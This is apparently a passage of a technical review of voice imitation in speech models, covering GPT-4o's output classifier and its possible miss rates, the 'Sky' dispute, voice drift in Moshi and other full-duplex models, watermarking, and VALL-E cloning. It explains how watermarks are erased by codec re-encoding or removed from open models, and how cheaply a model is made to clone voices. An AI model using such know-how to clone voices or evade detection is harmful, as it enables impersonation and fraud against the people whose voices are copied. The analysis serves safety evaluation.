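Precision changes with the share of unapproved voices in the test, even if the classifier stays the same. Let $\pi$ be that share and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the proportion of innocent conversations that the classifier cuts off. With recall at 1,

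$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + f(1-\pi)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If half the test cases were imitations, a precision of 0.96 implies a false-alarm rate of $0.04/0.96$, or about 4.2%. OpenAI does not report how often imitation occurs in live conversations. If, for illustration, it occurs in one in 10,000, then among 10,000 conversations the classifier would stop the one real case and about 417 conversations without imitation, a precision of 0.24%.

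OpenAI doesn't publish the mix, and other mixes give very different answers.

| Imitations in the test | Implied false-alarm rate | Innocent conversations cut off per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5% | 3,750 |
| 50% | 4.2% | 417 |
| 10% | 0.46% | 46 |
| 1% | 0.042% | 4 |

To reach a precision of 0.96 in live use at this frequency, the classifier could wrongly cut off no more than one conversation in about 240,000. The published figure therefore applies only to OpenAI's test set, unless imitation is far more common than "rare" suggests.

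The classifier may still work well. A product that ended one innocent conversation in 24, as the 50% row implies, would be hard to use, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower. OpenAI may also have deliberately filled the test with difficult cases. For a customer, the useful number would be the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

### What zero misses can prove

A perfect recall score also leaves room for failure. If the classifier misses a proportion $m$ of imitations, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

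$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean run of 100 trials is compatible with a miss rate of about 3%, and a run of 1,000 with about 0.3%. OpenAI doesn't give $n$.

The limit depends mainly on how many genuine imitations the test included. If GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt in only 50 of 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the rate of missed imitations would be about 6%, however well the classifier did on the other 950. The calculation also assumes that the imitations in the test resemble those that users will encounter. OpenAI could not test the voices of all its future users, and some of them will sound like the preset voice.

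### How far to trust the second layer

In his blog post *8th August 2024*, Simon Willison (2024) described the imitation as a "now fixed" bug. He concluded that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice, but that OpenAI had "locked that down".

Training and the classifier work in different ways, so an imitation reaches the user unchecked only if both fail. If the model produced one imitation per 10,000 conversations and the classifier missed 0.3% of imitations, an undetected imitation would occur about once in 3.3 million conversations. Even a mediocre classifier would remove most of the risk that training leaves.

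OpenAI does not claim to have fixed the behaviour and still lists it as a weakness. Users may also hear some of the imitation before the system stops the output. If forum posts about ChatGPT copying its users are accurate, the classifier reacted only after a whole remark in one case, and very late or not at all in another. These few posts aren't enough to estimate a miss rate, but they are some evidence that the classifier doesn't catch 100% of cases in the live product.

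Results from controlled tests also don't always hold in real use. One of the verifiers in Gautam's study had an equal error rate of 29.8% on a benchmark made from real calls and 51.3%, no better than guessing, on live traffic. Phone lines and varied microphones may explain much of the difference, and they wouldn't affect a check on GPT-4o's output. But the evidence for OpenAI's classifier comes entirely from the company's internal evaluations, and OpenAI hasn't published the sample size, mix of cases, threshold or delay.

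### The "Sky" dispute

Neither layer checks whether the approved voice imitates someone else's. In May 2024, three months before the safety report, OpenAI faced a dispute over whether one of its approved voices was an imitation.

Sky was one of five voices that OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since September 2023. After the company demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, many listeners thought Sky sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted the word "her" on the day of the release. Johansson said she had turned down his requests to license her voice. By her account, in Fortune (2024), OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to take Sky down after her lawyers wrote to Altman. The company paused the voice on 19 May.

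According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. OpenAI selected five actors and recorded them in June and July. On 11 September, Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and he approached her team again on 10 May 2024.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this order of events with documents, recordings and interviews. Its reporters also found that the Sky actor's natural voice, in brief recordings of her first voice test, sounded identical to the AI version. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. This is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't clone Johansson's voice, but weaker evidence about whether anyone at the company wanted a similar one, because an employer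 can choose an actor for a resemblance without telling her.

For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen actresses who were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was.

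The laboratory estimated the same vocal tract length for Sky and Johansson, but Sky's pitch was slightly higher and Johansson's voice was breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, judged the voices "similar but likely not identical". Another expert found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024).

A classifier like GPT-4o's could not have caught a resemblance between the Sky preset and Johansson's voice, because it compares the output only with the chosen preset. It would pass Sky's output even if Sky were a clone of her voice. The training has the same limit, because it teaches the model to reproduce whatever voice sample OpenAI puts in the system message.

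The time to compare a preset voice with the voices of real people is during casting, before it goes on the approved list. Even then, a similarity threshold wouldn't settle whether to approve the voice. A threshold strict enough to reject Sky for sounding like Johansson might also reject it for sounding like Hathaway and Russell, and it would stop an actor from selling her own natural voice. The Sky actor said the backlash at times "feels personal" because the voice is her natural one.

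A company may also be legally at fault even if it cloned no one's voice. The Washington Post cites a 1980s case in which Ford hired an impersonator for its advertisements after the singer Bette Midler declined to take part. A US appeals court ruled in Midler's favour. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, thought Johansson might have a strong case too. The lawyer Mark Humphrey said a jury would probably have to assess whether Sky was identifiable as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and his approaches to Johansson, neither of which an analysis of the audio would reveal, counted against OpenAI.

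## Moshi and GPT-Live: imitation in models that listen while they speak

GPT-4o takes turns with its user, and it may have begun to imitate people when it missed the end of a turn. Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, so they have no turn boundaries to miss. Kyutai released Moshi, a full-duplex model, in September 2024 and published data on how often its voice became more like the other speaker's. When OpenAI released GPT-Live, also full-duplex, in July 2026, it published a judgement but no figures.

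### A stream for each speaker

Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds. Each step has 17 tokens: one text token for Moshi's words ($w_t$), eight audio tokens for Moshi's sound ($a_t$) and eight for the user's ($u_t$). Défossez and colleagues trained the model to predict all of them from the conversation so far, $c$:

$$p(w_t,a_t,u_t\mid c)=p(w_t\mid c)\;p(a_t\mid w_t,c)\;p(u_t\mid w_t,a_t,c).$$

During a live conversation, the software samples Moshi's text and audio from these predictions. It ignores the prediction for the user's audio and feeds in the user's actual audio instead. While only the user is talking, Moshi's audio stream is nearly silent.

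This design addresses one suspected cause of GPT-4o's imitation, which is that the model continued past its own turn and generated the user's next line. Moshi constantly predicts the user's speech, probably in something like the user's voice, but that prediction goes to a separate stream that nobody hears. Moshi could still speak its own words in the wrong voice, because it predicts $a_t$ from a context that includes the user's tokens.

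GPT-4o takes its voice from a recording in the system message. Moshi has no such recording and learns its voice in the last of four training stages.

| Stage | Audio | Whose voice is on Moshi's stream | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 million hours, mostly English | Everyone's, mixed in a single stream | 1,000,000 |
| Post-training | The same recordings, split by speaker with software | One speaker picked at random | 100,000 |
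| Telephone calls | 2,000 hours with a channel for each caller | One of the two callers, picked at random | 10,000 |
| Instruction tuning | More than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation | One actor's | 30,000 |

For the last stage, an actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. Kyutai conditioned a text-to-speech model on her voice and used it to generate Moshi's side of every conversation. The user's side had a randomly chosen voice, so the model could not learn to predict Moshi's voice from the user's.

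Kyutai also altered the user's audio in these conversations, changing the volume in half of the examples, adding background noise to 30%, and adding echo and reverberation to 30%. The echo included a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's own speech, such as a microphone near a loudspeaker would pick up. Kyutai made these changes to make Moshi robust in general and didn't measure their effect on Moshi's voice. If noise helps push a model out of its assigned voice, as Ars Technica suspected of GPT-4o, this training could help prevent that.

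### The voice-consistency test

Défossez and colleagues list unauthorised voice generation among the risks of a speech-to-speech model, and they tested Moshi for it. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, and used WavLM, a speaker-verification model, to compute an embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech. They compared each embedding with those of Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment in the same conversation. They left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds so that Moshi's first segment would not be compared with itself.

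The team compared 10,382 segments and found that 10,249 (98.7%) were closer to Moshi's reference and 133 (1.3%) to the other speaker's. They also checked whether Moshi's voice changed as a conversation went on.

| Start of segment | Segments | Closer to Moshi's own reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25–30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% |
| 30–35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35–40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% |
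| 40–45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% |

Défossez and colleagues conclude from this that a consistent voice during instruction tuning is enough to keep the model in that voice, with no further control while it runs. If all 133 exceptions were imitations, a user would hear one about every 45 minutes of conversation, which is a lot for a product without an output classifier. But they may not be imitations, because embeddings of short segments are unreliable, laughter can cause errors in speaker verification, and some of the synthetic speakers may have sounded like Moshi to begin with. Listening to the 133 segments would settle much of this, but Défossez and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

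The table's five windows also omit some segments. They contain 10,051 segments and, judging by the percentages, about 97 exceptions. If both sets of figures describe the same data, the other 331 segments include about 36 exceptions, a rate of 11%. These segments must have started between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds. There are too few to prove anything, but the later ones would be the natural place to look for drift.

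A larger problem is that the test measures only which reference a segment is closer to, not whether it matches either. If Moshi switched to a stranger's voice that scored 0.20 against its own reference and 0.15 against the user's, the test would count the segment as consistent, even though both scores are typical of unrelated people. A blend halfway between the two voices could also pass. Moshi's reference comes from the conversation itself rather than the actor's recordings, so the test would judge a conversation that began in the wrong voice against that voice.

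Kyutai also tested Moshi with a synthetic partner, and its protocol doesn't mention the coughs and road noise that may have triggered some of GPT-4o's imitations. The imitation rate for real users could therefore be higher or lower than 1.3%.

### Separate streams leave the cloning ability in place

In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA turned Moshi into a voice-cloning system with only six hours of training on eight GPUs. They started from Moshi's published weights and kept its architecture. Before each conversation, they placed a short voice sample on the model's own audio stream, as if the model had just been speaking in that voice, and a steady 440 Hz tone on the user's stream. They trained the model on 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation in which its replies continued in the sample's voice.

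The resulting model, PersonaPlex, can clone voices that were not in its training data. Its speech scored an average of 0.57 for similarity to the voice sample, compared with 0.10 for the original Moshi, which takes no sample and speaks in its own voice. With a quarter of the training data, PersonaPlex still scored 0.54. This small drop suggests that Moshi had kept most of the ability from earlier training stages, when it had to continue recordings of all kinds of speakers, although the new training must have taught some of it.

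Moshi's internal activations also contain information about the user's voice. Kuzmin and colleagues could identify speakers from these activations, and found that this became much easier within the first few turns of a conversation. So Moshi can copy a voice on its own stream and has detailed information about the user's voice on the other, and only its training keeps it from using that information to copy the user.

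### Drift over ten minutes

Kyutai's table stops at 45 seconds. The best later measurement, from Kim, Lee and colleagues' *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), runs to ten minutes. They held 90 simulated conversations with each of four models: Moshi, PersonaPlex, Raon-SpeechChat from the Korean company Krafton, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 from the Chinese group OpenBMB. A language model with a synthetic voice played the user and responded to what the tested model said. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the tested model's speech in the first minute, then compared two- to three-second pieces of its later speech with that average.

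| Model | Second minute | Fifth minute | Eighth minute | Last minute with enough data | Conversations in the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.560 (ninth) | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.284 (tenth) | 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.688 | 0.234 (tenth) | 12 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.734 (tenth) | 27 |

Moshi's voice does drift, though slowly. The last figure for Moshi comes from only 11 conversations, because the simulation ended a session when the model failed to respond three times in a row, and most of Moshi's sessions had already ended that way. The decline up to the eighth minute is better evidence. Garbled sound doesn't explain that decline, because Moshi's speech stayed clear throughout that time. A transcription program's output differed from the model's own text on no more than 2.5% of words.

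Garbling does explain part of the collapse in PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat. In the tenth minute, the same error rate was about 98% for both models, and speaker embeddings of speech this garbled have little meaning.

PersonaPlex may also have lost its voice sample, which comes at the start of the conversation, because the model keeps only the last four minutes in its context. Once the sample is gone, the model has only its own recent speech to copy, so errors can build up. Similarity fell slowly until the fourth minute (0.698) and then quickly, to 0.437 by the seventh. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned PersonaPlex to behave in long conversations as it does in short ones, which raised similarity over the last two minutes from 0.337 to 0.531. When they also kept the opening prompt in context permanently and compressed the older conversation, similarity rose to 0.617. But Raon-SpeechChat keeps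 its whole conversation in context and collapsed anyway, so a lost sample can't be the only cause.

A voice learned in training seems to stay more consistent than one supplied as a sample. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that when the speech decoder of another full-duplex model cloned an unfamiliar speaker, speaker similarity fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over a long context. It attributes the drift mainly to zero-shot cloning. This supports Kyutai's decision to train Moshi on one actor's voice.

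None of these measurements shows what the voice drifts toward. Similarity to the original voice falls whether the model copies its user, settles on a third voice or merely distorts the original. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) documents a clear case of a third voice in Qwen3-Omni, which was not presented as full-duplex. After brief fine-tuning on new speakers, the model kept its assigned English voice when it answered written questions. When the questions were spoken, similarity to the assigned voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81 for one voice and 0.74 for another. The answers were in the voice of the Chinese speaker from the same fine-tuning data, who had not asked the questions.

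Kim and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities with their existing recordings. Their simulated user spoke in a single synthetic voice, so they would only need to also compare each piece of the model's speech with that voice.

### OpenAI's judgement on GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card*, dated 8 July 2026, covers GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. Internal and external red teamers tested the models in several languages without the product's surrounding safeguards. They ran the first round before the models had received any safety training, to establish a baseline, and two more as OpenAI improved the models. Their topics included impersonation, identifying speakers by voice, and disturbances in the audio.

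The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It described other areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, as "policy-compliant by default".

OpenAI says GPT-Live behaved acceptably without safety training or outside safeguards. This is a marked change from 2024, when OpenAI called unintentional voice generation a continuing weakness of GPT-4o.

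It is less clear how much that means for unrequested imitation. Red teamers who test cloning usually ask the model to copy someone, and the model complies with policy if it declines or can't do it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers also checked for spontaneous changes of voice. Although the early models lacked safety training, OpenAI may already have taught them to speak in preset voices, which is the main thing that keeps both GPT-4o and Moshi from using others.

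OpenAI did not publish an imitation rate, a voice-matching score or the number of test conversations for GPT-Live. The results in the system card cover eight categories of content, including self-harm and gore, and none concerns the sound of the voice. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had at least published the precision and recall of its classifier.

If GPT-Live does imitate less, its design may be part of the reason. OpenAI says the older Advanced Voice Mode detected turns by silence, so a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn. GPT-Live processes sound continuously, so a cough doesn't have to be treated as a separate, almost empty user turn, which may have triggered some of GPT-4o's imitations. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Live also keeps the two speakers in separate streams. If it does, the user would not hear any prediction of their next line, as in Moshi.

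Training data could matter just as much. Training on conversations between one consistent assistant voice and many different users would have the same effect on GPT-Live as it had on Moshi. Both explanations are conjecture, and the testers may simply have missed a rare fault. If imitation occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a team that held 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of never hearing it. More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. If each had one conversation with GPT-Live that week, a fault in one conversation per million would affect more than 150 people.

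In its launch post, OpenAI promises safeguards to prevent GPT-Live from imitating a real person's voice, and it limits the model in ChatGPT to nine predefined voices. The company's general safety system checks inputs and outputs during a conversation and can steer the model, interrupt it or end the call. OpenAI doesn't say whether that system includes a speaker-matching classifier like GPT-4o's.

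OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page now lists GPT-Live-1.1, a newer version than the one tested, as the current model. The company's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* announces telephone support and more reliable long sessions for developers. The open models drifted most in long sessions. Outside researchers could run the same measurement on GPT-Live, since Kim and colleagues have already connected GPT-Live-1 to their test system, though only in the role of the user.

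### Watermarks on the output

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies audio as machine-made. It can help expose a recording of an imitated voice, but it doesn't prevent the imitation. Défossez and colleagues tried two approaches to watermarking Moshi's audio and had little success with either.

They began with AudioSeal, an open tool that adds an inaudible mark to finished audio. The table gives its average detection score over 1,000 generated recordings, where a score near 1 means the detector found the mark.

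| Audio | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.086 | 0.247 |
| Watermarked, unchanged | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Watermarked, with added noise | 0.709 | 0.902 |
| Watermarked, passed through the RVQGAN codec | 0.110 | 0.266 |
| Watermarked, passed through Mimi | 0.081 | 0.240 |

After watermarked speech was compressed and decompressed with Moshi's own codec, Mimi, it was indistinguishable from unmarked speech. This can happen without a deliberate attack, because a neural codec keeps only the information needed to rebuild the speech and discards the rest, including a watermark designed to be inaudible.

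The team then considered marking the tokens instead of the sound, a method that works for text. A secret rule uses the preceding tokens to make some choices for the next token slightly more likely, and a detector that has the rule counts how often those choices appear. With audio, the detector must first convert the sound back into tokens, and these often differ from the originals. After one pass through Mimi's decoder and encoder, the token that carries linguistic content was unchanged 77% of the time, and the last of the eight tokens only 30% of the time. Shifting the audio by 40 milliseconds, half a frame, lowered these figures to 48% and 15%.

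The errors compound because the detector needs the preceding tokens as well as the marked one. If the rule used two preceding content tokens and errors were independent, all three tokens would survive re-encoding with probability $0.766^3 \approx 0.45$, even in untouched audio. Défossez and colleagues call the attempt a negative result. They suggest training a codec whose tokens stay the same after re-encoding, or watermarking Moshi's text, though a short conversation has too few words for a reliable watermark. They also warn that open release makes a watermark easy to remove. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its watermark by disabling one line of code.

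OpenAI runs GPT-Live on its own servers, so users can't switch off a watermark that way. On 31 July 2026, about three weeks after launch, OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and its developer interface. OpenAI had introduced the scheme for images that May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

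Anyone can upload an audio file to OpenAI's public verification tool, which checks for the watermark and metadata about the file's origin. The tool can recognise OpenAI's audio only if one of these signals is still present, so a negative result doesn't show that a person made the recording. In its launch post, OpenAI gives no detection rates for audio and doesn't say whether SynthID survives the kind of compression that erased AudioSeal's mark.

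## Microsoft's VALL-E and VALL-E 2

Microsoft's researchers wanted a model that could take on any voice, whereas OpenAI and Kyutai wanted their conversational models to stay in one assigned voice. VALL-E, which the researchers described in January 2023, can read a text aloud in the voice of a speaker not in its training data, using a three-second recording of that person's speech. In June 2024 they presented VALL-E 2 as the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". Microsoft explained in detail how both models work but did not release them.

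### One model for the outline, another for the detail

VALL-E needs the text to be spoken, a recording of the target speaker and a transcript of that recording. It represents speech as 75 frames per second with eight tokens per frame, so ten seconds of speech take 6,000 tokens, and predicting them one at a time would be slow. Wang and colleagues therefore used one model to predict tokens from the first codebook, which carries much of the speaker's identity, and another for the other seven, which add finer detail.

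The first model predicts only the tokens from the first codebook, in order. Its input is the sample's transcript and the new text, both written as phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), followed by the sample's first-codebook tokens. It continues the token sequence until it produces an end marker. The number of frames a sentence needs depends on how fast the speaker talks, and predicting tokens in order allows the length to be determined during generation.

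The second model fills in codebooks two to eight. The length is now fixed, so this model can predict a whole codebook at once, and it needs seven passes for the seven codebooks. Call the phonemes $x$, the sample's tokens $\tilde{C}$ and the new speech $C$, where $c_{t,j}$ is the token from codebook $j$ in frame $t$. Together the two models compute

$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}) = \prod_{t} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1}, \tilde{c}_{:,1}, x)\;\prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid C_{:,<j}, \tilde{C}, x).$$

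Ten seconds of speech therefore takes 750 steps for the first model and seven for the second. VALL-E picks the first model's tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it reads the same sentence with different timing and emphasis each time. For the second model, it always picks the most likely token.

Both of VALL-E's component models need the voice sample to match the speaker. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on the successor, which has the same two-part structure. Speaker similarity was 0.639 when both models received the sample and 0.385 when only the first did. When only the second did, it could not correct the first model's voice errors, and similarity fell to 0.169, about the level of two unrelated people.

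Earlier text-to-speech systems were trained on at most about 600 hours of transcribed speech. VALL-E's 60,000 hours of audiobooks had no transcripts, so Wang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of transcribed speech and used it to transcribe the audiobooks. The resulting transcripts contained errors, but the team expected the quantity and variety of the data to make up for them.

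### How VALL-E compared with earlier systems

Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which they considered the best zero-shot system available, using recordings from LibriSpeech and VCTK. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings from the same volunteer project as VALL-E's training data, but by different readers. VCTK contains short sentences read by 108 English speakers with a wide range of accents. For 40 LibriSpeech voices and 60 VCTK voices, six native speakers rated from 1 to 5 how much each clip resembled the target speaker.

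| Speech | Listener rating, LibriSpeech | Listener rating, VCTK | Embedding similarity, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 | 0.337 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 | 0.580 |
| Real recording of the speaker | 4.50 | 4.29 | 0.754 |

VALL-E came close to real recordings on audiobook voices. On VCTK it was only slightly ahead of YourTTS, which had the advantage of having trained on 49 of the 60 speakers. Wang and colleagues attributed VALL-E's weaker result on VCTK to its training data, which contained few strong accents.

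Twelve listeners also compared pairs of clips for naturalness, on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred VALL-E to YourTTS by 0.12 on LibriSpeech and 0.23 on VCTK. They preferred real LibriSpeech recordings to VALL-E by 0.17, but had no significant preference between VALL-E and real VCTK recordings, possibly in part because some of those recordings are noisy.

VALL-E's main weakness was reliability. It slurred, skipped or repeated some words, and a speech recogniser mistranscribed 5.9% of the words in its output, compared with 2.2% in real recordings. The team expected zero-shot speech synthesis to be "almost solved" by larger models and more data.

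### Repetition-aware sampling

VALL-E 2 kept the two-model design but changed how the first model produces its tokens, including how it randomly chooses a token at each step. An unlikely token is usually a mistake, and a ten-second clip requires 750 choices, so even a 1% chance of a bad token at each step would produce seven or eight bad tokens on average.

The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold $v$, then picks from that set. This removes unlikely tokens but can trap the model in silence. If the token for silence has a probability of 0.95 at every step of a pause and $v = 0.8$, the set contains only that token, so the pause never ends. Sampling from all the tokens would give a 5% chance of ending the pause at each step and a 98% chance of ending it within a second (75 steps), since $1 -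 0.95^{75} \approx 0.98$.

Chen and colleagues combined the two methods. At each step:

1. The first model computes a probability for every possible token.
2. The software picks a candidate by nucleus sampling.
3. It counts how often the candidate occurs in a window of the last $K$ tokens and divides by $K$ to get a repetition ratio $r$.
4. If $r$ is above a threshold, it drops the candidate and picks again from all the tokens. Otherwise it keeps the candidate.

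VALL-E 2 uses $K = 10$ and a threshold of 0.1, so it looks back only about 0.13 seconds. Taken literally, the formula counts the candidate token itself, so one earlier occurrence in the window is enough to trigger a new pick. The new pick may still be the same token, which lets natural pauses continue. The extra step takes almost no time, because nearly all the computation goes into calculating the probabilities.

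With this safeguard, the model could run even at $v = 0$, where it picks the most likely token unless that token repeats. When Chen and colleagues retrained the original VALL-E on the same data as VALL-E 2, the speech recogniser mistranscribed 3.1% of its words on LibriSpeech. For VALL-E 2 the error rate was 1.5%, slightly lower than the 1.6% for real recordings.

### Grouping the codes

The other change shortens the sequence. Instead of one first-codebook token per step, the first model predicts a group of $G$ consecutive tokens. For $T$ seconds of speech it needs

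$$N = \frac{75\,T}{G}$$

steps. At each step the model compares the new position with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons within the audio grows roughly with $N^2$. Doubling the group size halves the steps and cuts these comparisons to about a quarter.

The drawback is that the model predicts all the tokens in a group from the same earlier context, so its prediction of each token can't take the others in the group into account. Chen and colleagues used LibriSpeech to measure the effect, with a different recording of the same speaker as the sample.

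| Tokens per group | Steps for ten seconds | Embedding similarity | Words misheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 0.643 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 375 | 0.635 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.615 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 94 | 0.566 | 4.2% |

Groups of two barely worsen either score, but groups of eight make both clearly worse. A group of eight covers about a tenth of a second, long enough for one speech sound to change into another.

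The codec also limits the similarity any version can reach. Real recordings scored 0.779, but only 0.715 after Chen and colleagues passed them through the codec. About half the gap between VALL-E 2 and real speech therefore comes from compression.

### What "human parity" means here

Chen and colleagues define human parity by three comparisons with real recordings. A speech recogniser must make fewer word errors on the synthetic speech, and listeners must rate it as more natural and more similar to the speaker in the sample. They say their conclusion about parity rests only on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets. Twenty native speakers of American English judged 40 test cases from LibriSpeech and 60 from VCTK. The similarity ratings, again from 1 to 5, were as follows:

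| Speech | LibriSpeech | VCTK, 3-second sample | VCTK, 5-second sample | VCTK, 10-second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 4.13 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.74 |
| VALL-E | 4.45 | 4.32 | 4.05 | 3.50 |
| VALL-E 2, single tokens | 4.61 | 4.42 | 4.28 | 3.95 |
| VALL-E 2, groups of two | 4.51 | 4.47 | 4.14 | 4.26 |

On LibriSpeech, the single-token version meets all three conditions, though its lead in naturalness is only 0.033 on a scale from −3 to 3. The version that groups tokens in pairs fails the naturalness condition, scoring −0.167.

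On VCTK, listeners preferred VALL-E 2 to real recordings for naturalness at every sample length. But its similarity rating at best tied with that of the real recordings, using three-second samples, and was well below it with ten-second samples. The single-token version also had more misheard words than real speech when it generated each sentence once (0.9% against 0.3% with three-second samples). It had fewer only when the researchers generated five versions of each sentence and kept the best. By the paper's own definition, the claim holds on LibriSpeech but not on VCTK.

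The LibriSpeech ratings are also odd, because listeners judged real recordings of a person to be less like that person than the synthetic copies from either VALL-E or VALL-E 2. In the 2023 test on the same collection, real recordings had scored 4.50 and VALL-E 4.38. The rating for real speech fell by 0.37 between the two tests, more than twice the difference between VALL-E and VALL-E 2 in the later test.

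A clone can be rated more similar to the sample than another recording of the real speaker. A person's mood, pace and microphone vary between recordings, while a clone reproduces those in the sample. A higher rating therefore shows that the clone closely matches one recording, but it might not convince someone who knows the speaker from many conversations.

On LibriSpeech, real recordings scored higher on embedding similarity (0.779) than VALL-E 2 (0.643), the reverse of the listener ratings. On VCTK, as the voice sample got longer, the single-token version's embedding similarity rose from 0.447 to 0.558 while its listener rating fell from 4.42 to 3.95. Longer samples also led to more misheard words, and listeners may have rated garbled clips lower regardless of the voice.

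### Do people take a clone for the real person?

A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't measure whether the listener would believe the caller. Later studies tested this more directly, using commercial cloning products because outside researchers can't run VALL-E 2.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a product from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices were artificial. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked the same question about 100 public figures, whose voices they cloned with a product from Cartesia. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, including many on blends of two voices. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". Barrington and colleagues' figures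 are for the median listener, and Tang and Groh's are averages over pairs.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

The studies' results on how good clones are differ mostly because one task was harder than the other. Barrington and colleagues recorded each speaker answering a series of prompts through the same web application. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, and their listeners often failed to match two real recordings of the same speaker. When both clips came from a single recording, the share judged to be the same speaker rose to 91%. Listeners accepted clones about 17% less often than a second real recording in one study and 14% less often in the other.

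These clones fell a little short of parity, but a clone that most people accept as the right person is good enough for a scam that involves many calls. The listeners in both studies were also paying close attention to the voice, which someone answering an unexpected call may not do.

Knowing the speaker's voice might protect people better, but neither study shows how much. Barrington and colleagues used strangers' voices. Tang and Groh used well-known voices, but listeners didn't correctly name the person in 78% of the judgements.

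Recognising that a voice is artificial is a separate task. Another 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study heard single clips and correctly identified 61% of clones as AI and 67% of real voices as real. They did better on longer and unscripted clips, so keeping a suspicious caller talking may help. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers from VCTK, the collection Microsoft had used. Their 50 listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Conditions favoured the clones, because the researchers used about four minutes of speech per person instead of a few seconds and regenerated clips with obvious faults.

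Lavan and colleagues also found that listeners were less likely to judge real speech as human when they heard it alongside convincing clones. A different group of 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with more obviously artificial voices and labelled 81% of the real recordings as human. A system can therefore match real recordings in such a test partly because the score for real recordings falls.

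In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not help them tell it from real speech.

Accents remain a weak point, as Wang and colleagues had suspected in 2023. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Their 67 listeners found that clones of accented speakers sounded less like the originals than clones of standard speakers did. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers, so the systems may have weakened the accents. Embeddings didn't show the gap in similarity once the researchers accounted for variation among each speaker's real recordings.

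More generally, embedding scores may overstate how convincing a clone is to people. Tang and Groh found that, at high similarity scores, listeners accepted clones less often than real recordings with the same score. The best of the 11 models they tested accounted for 61% of the variation in listeners' judgements that any model could explain.

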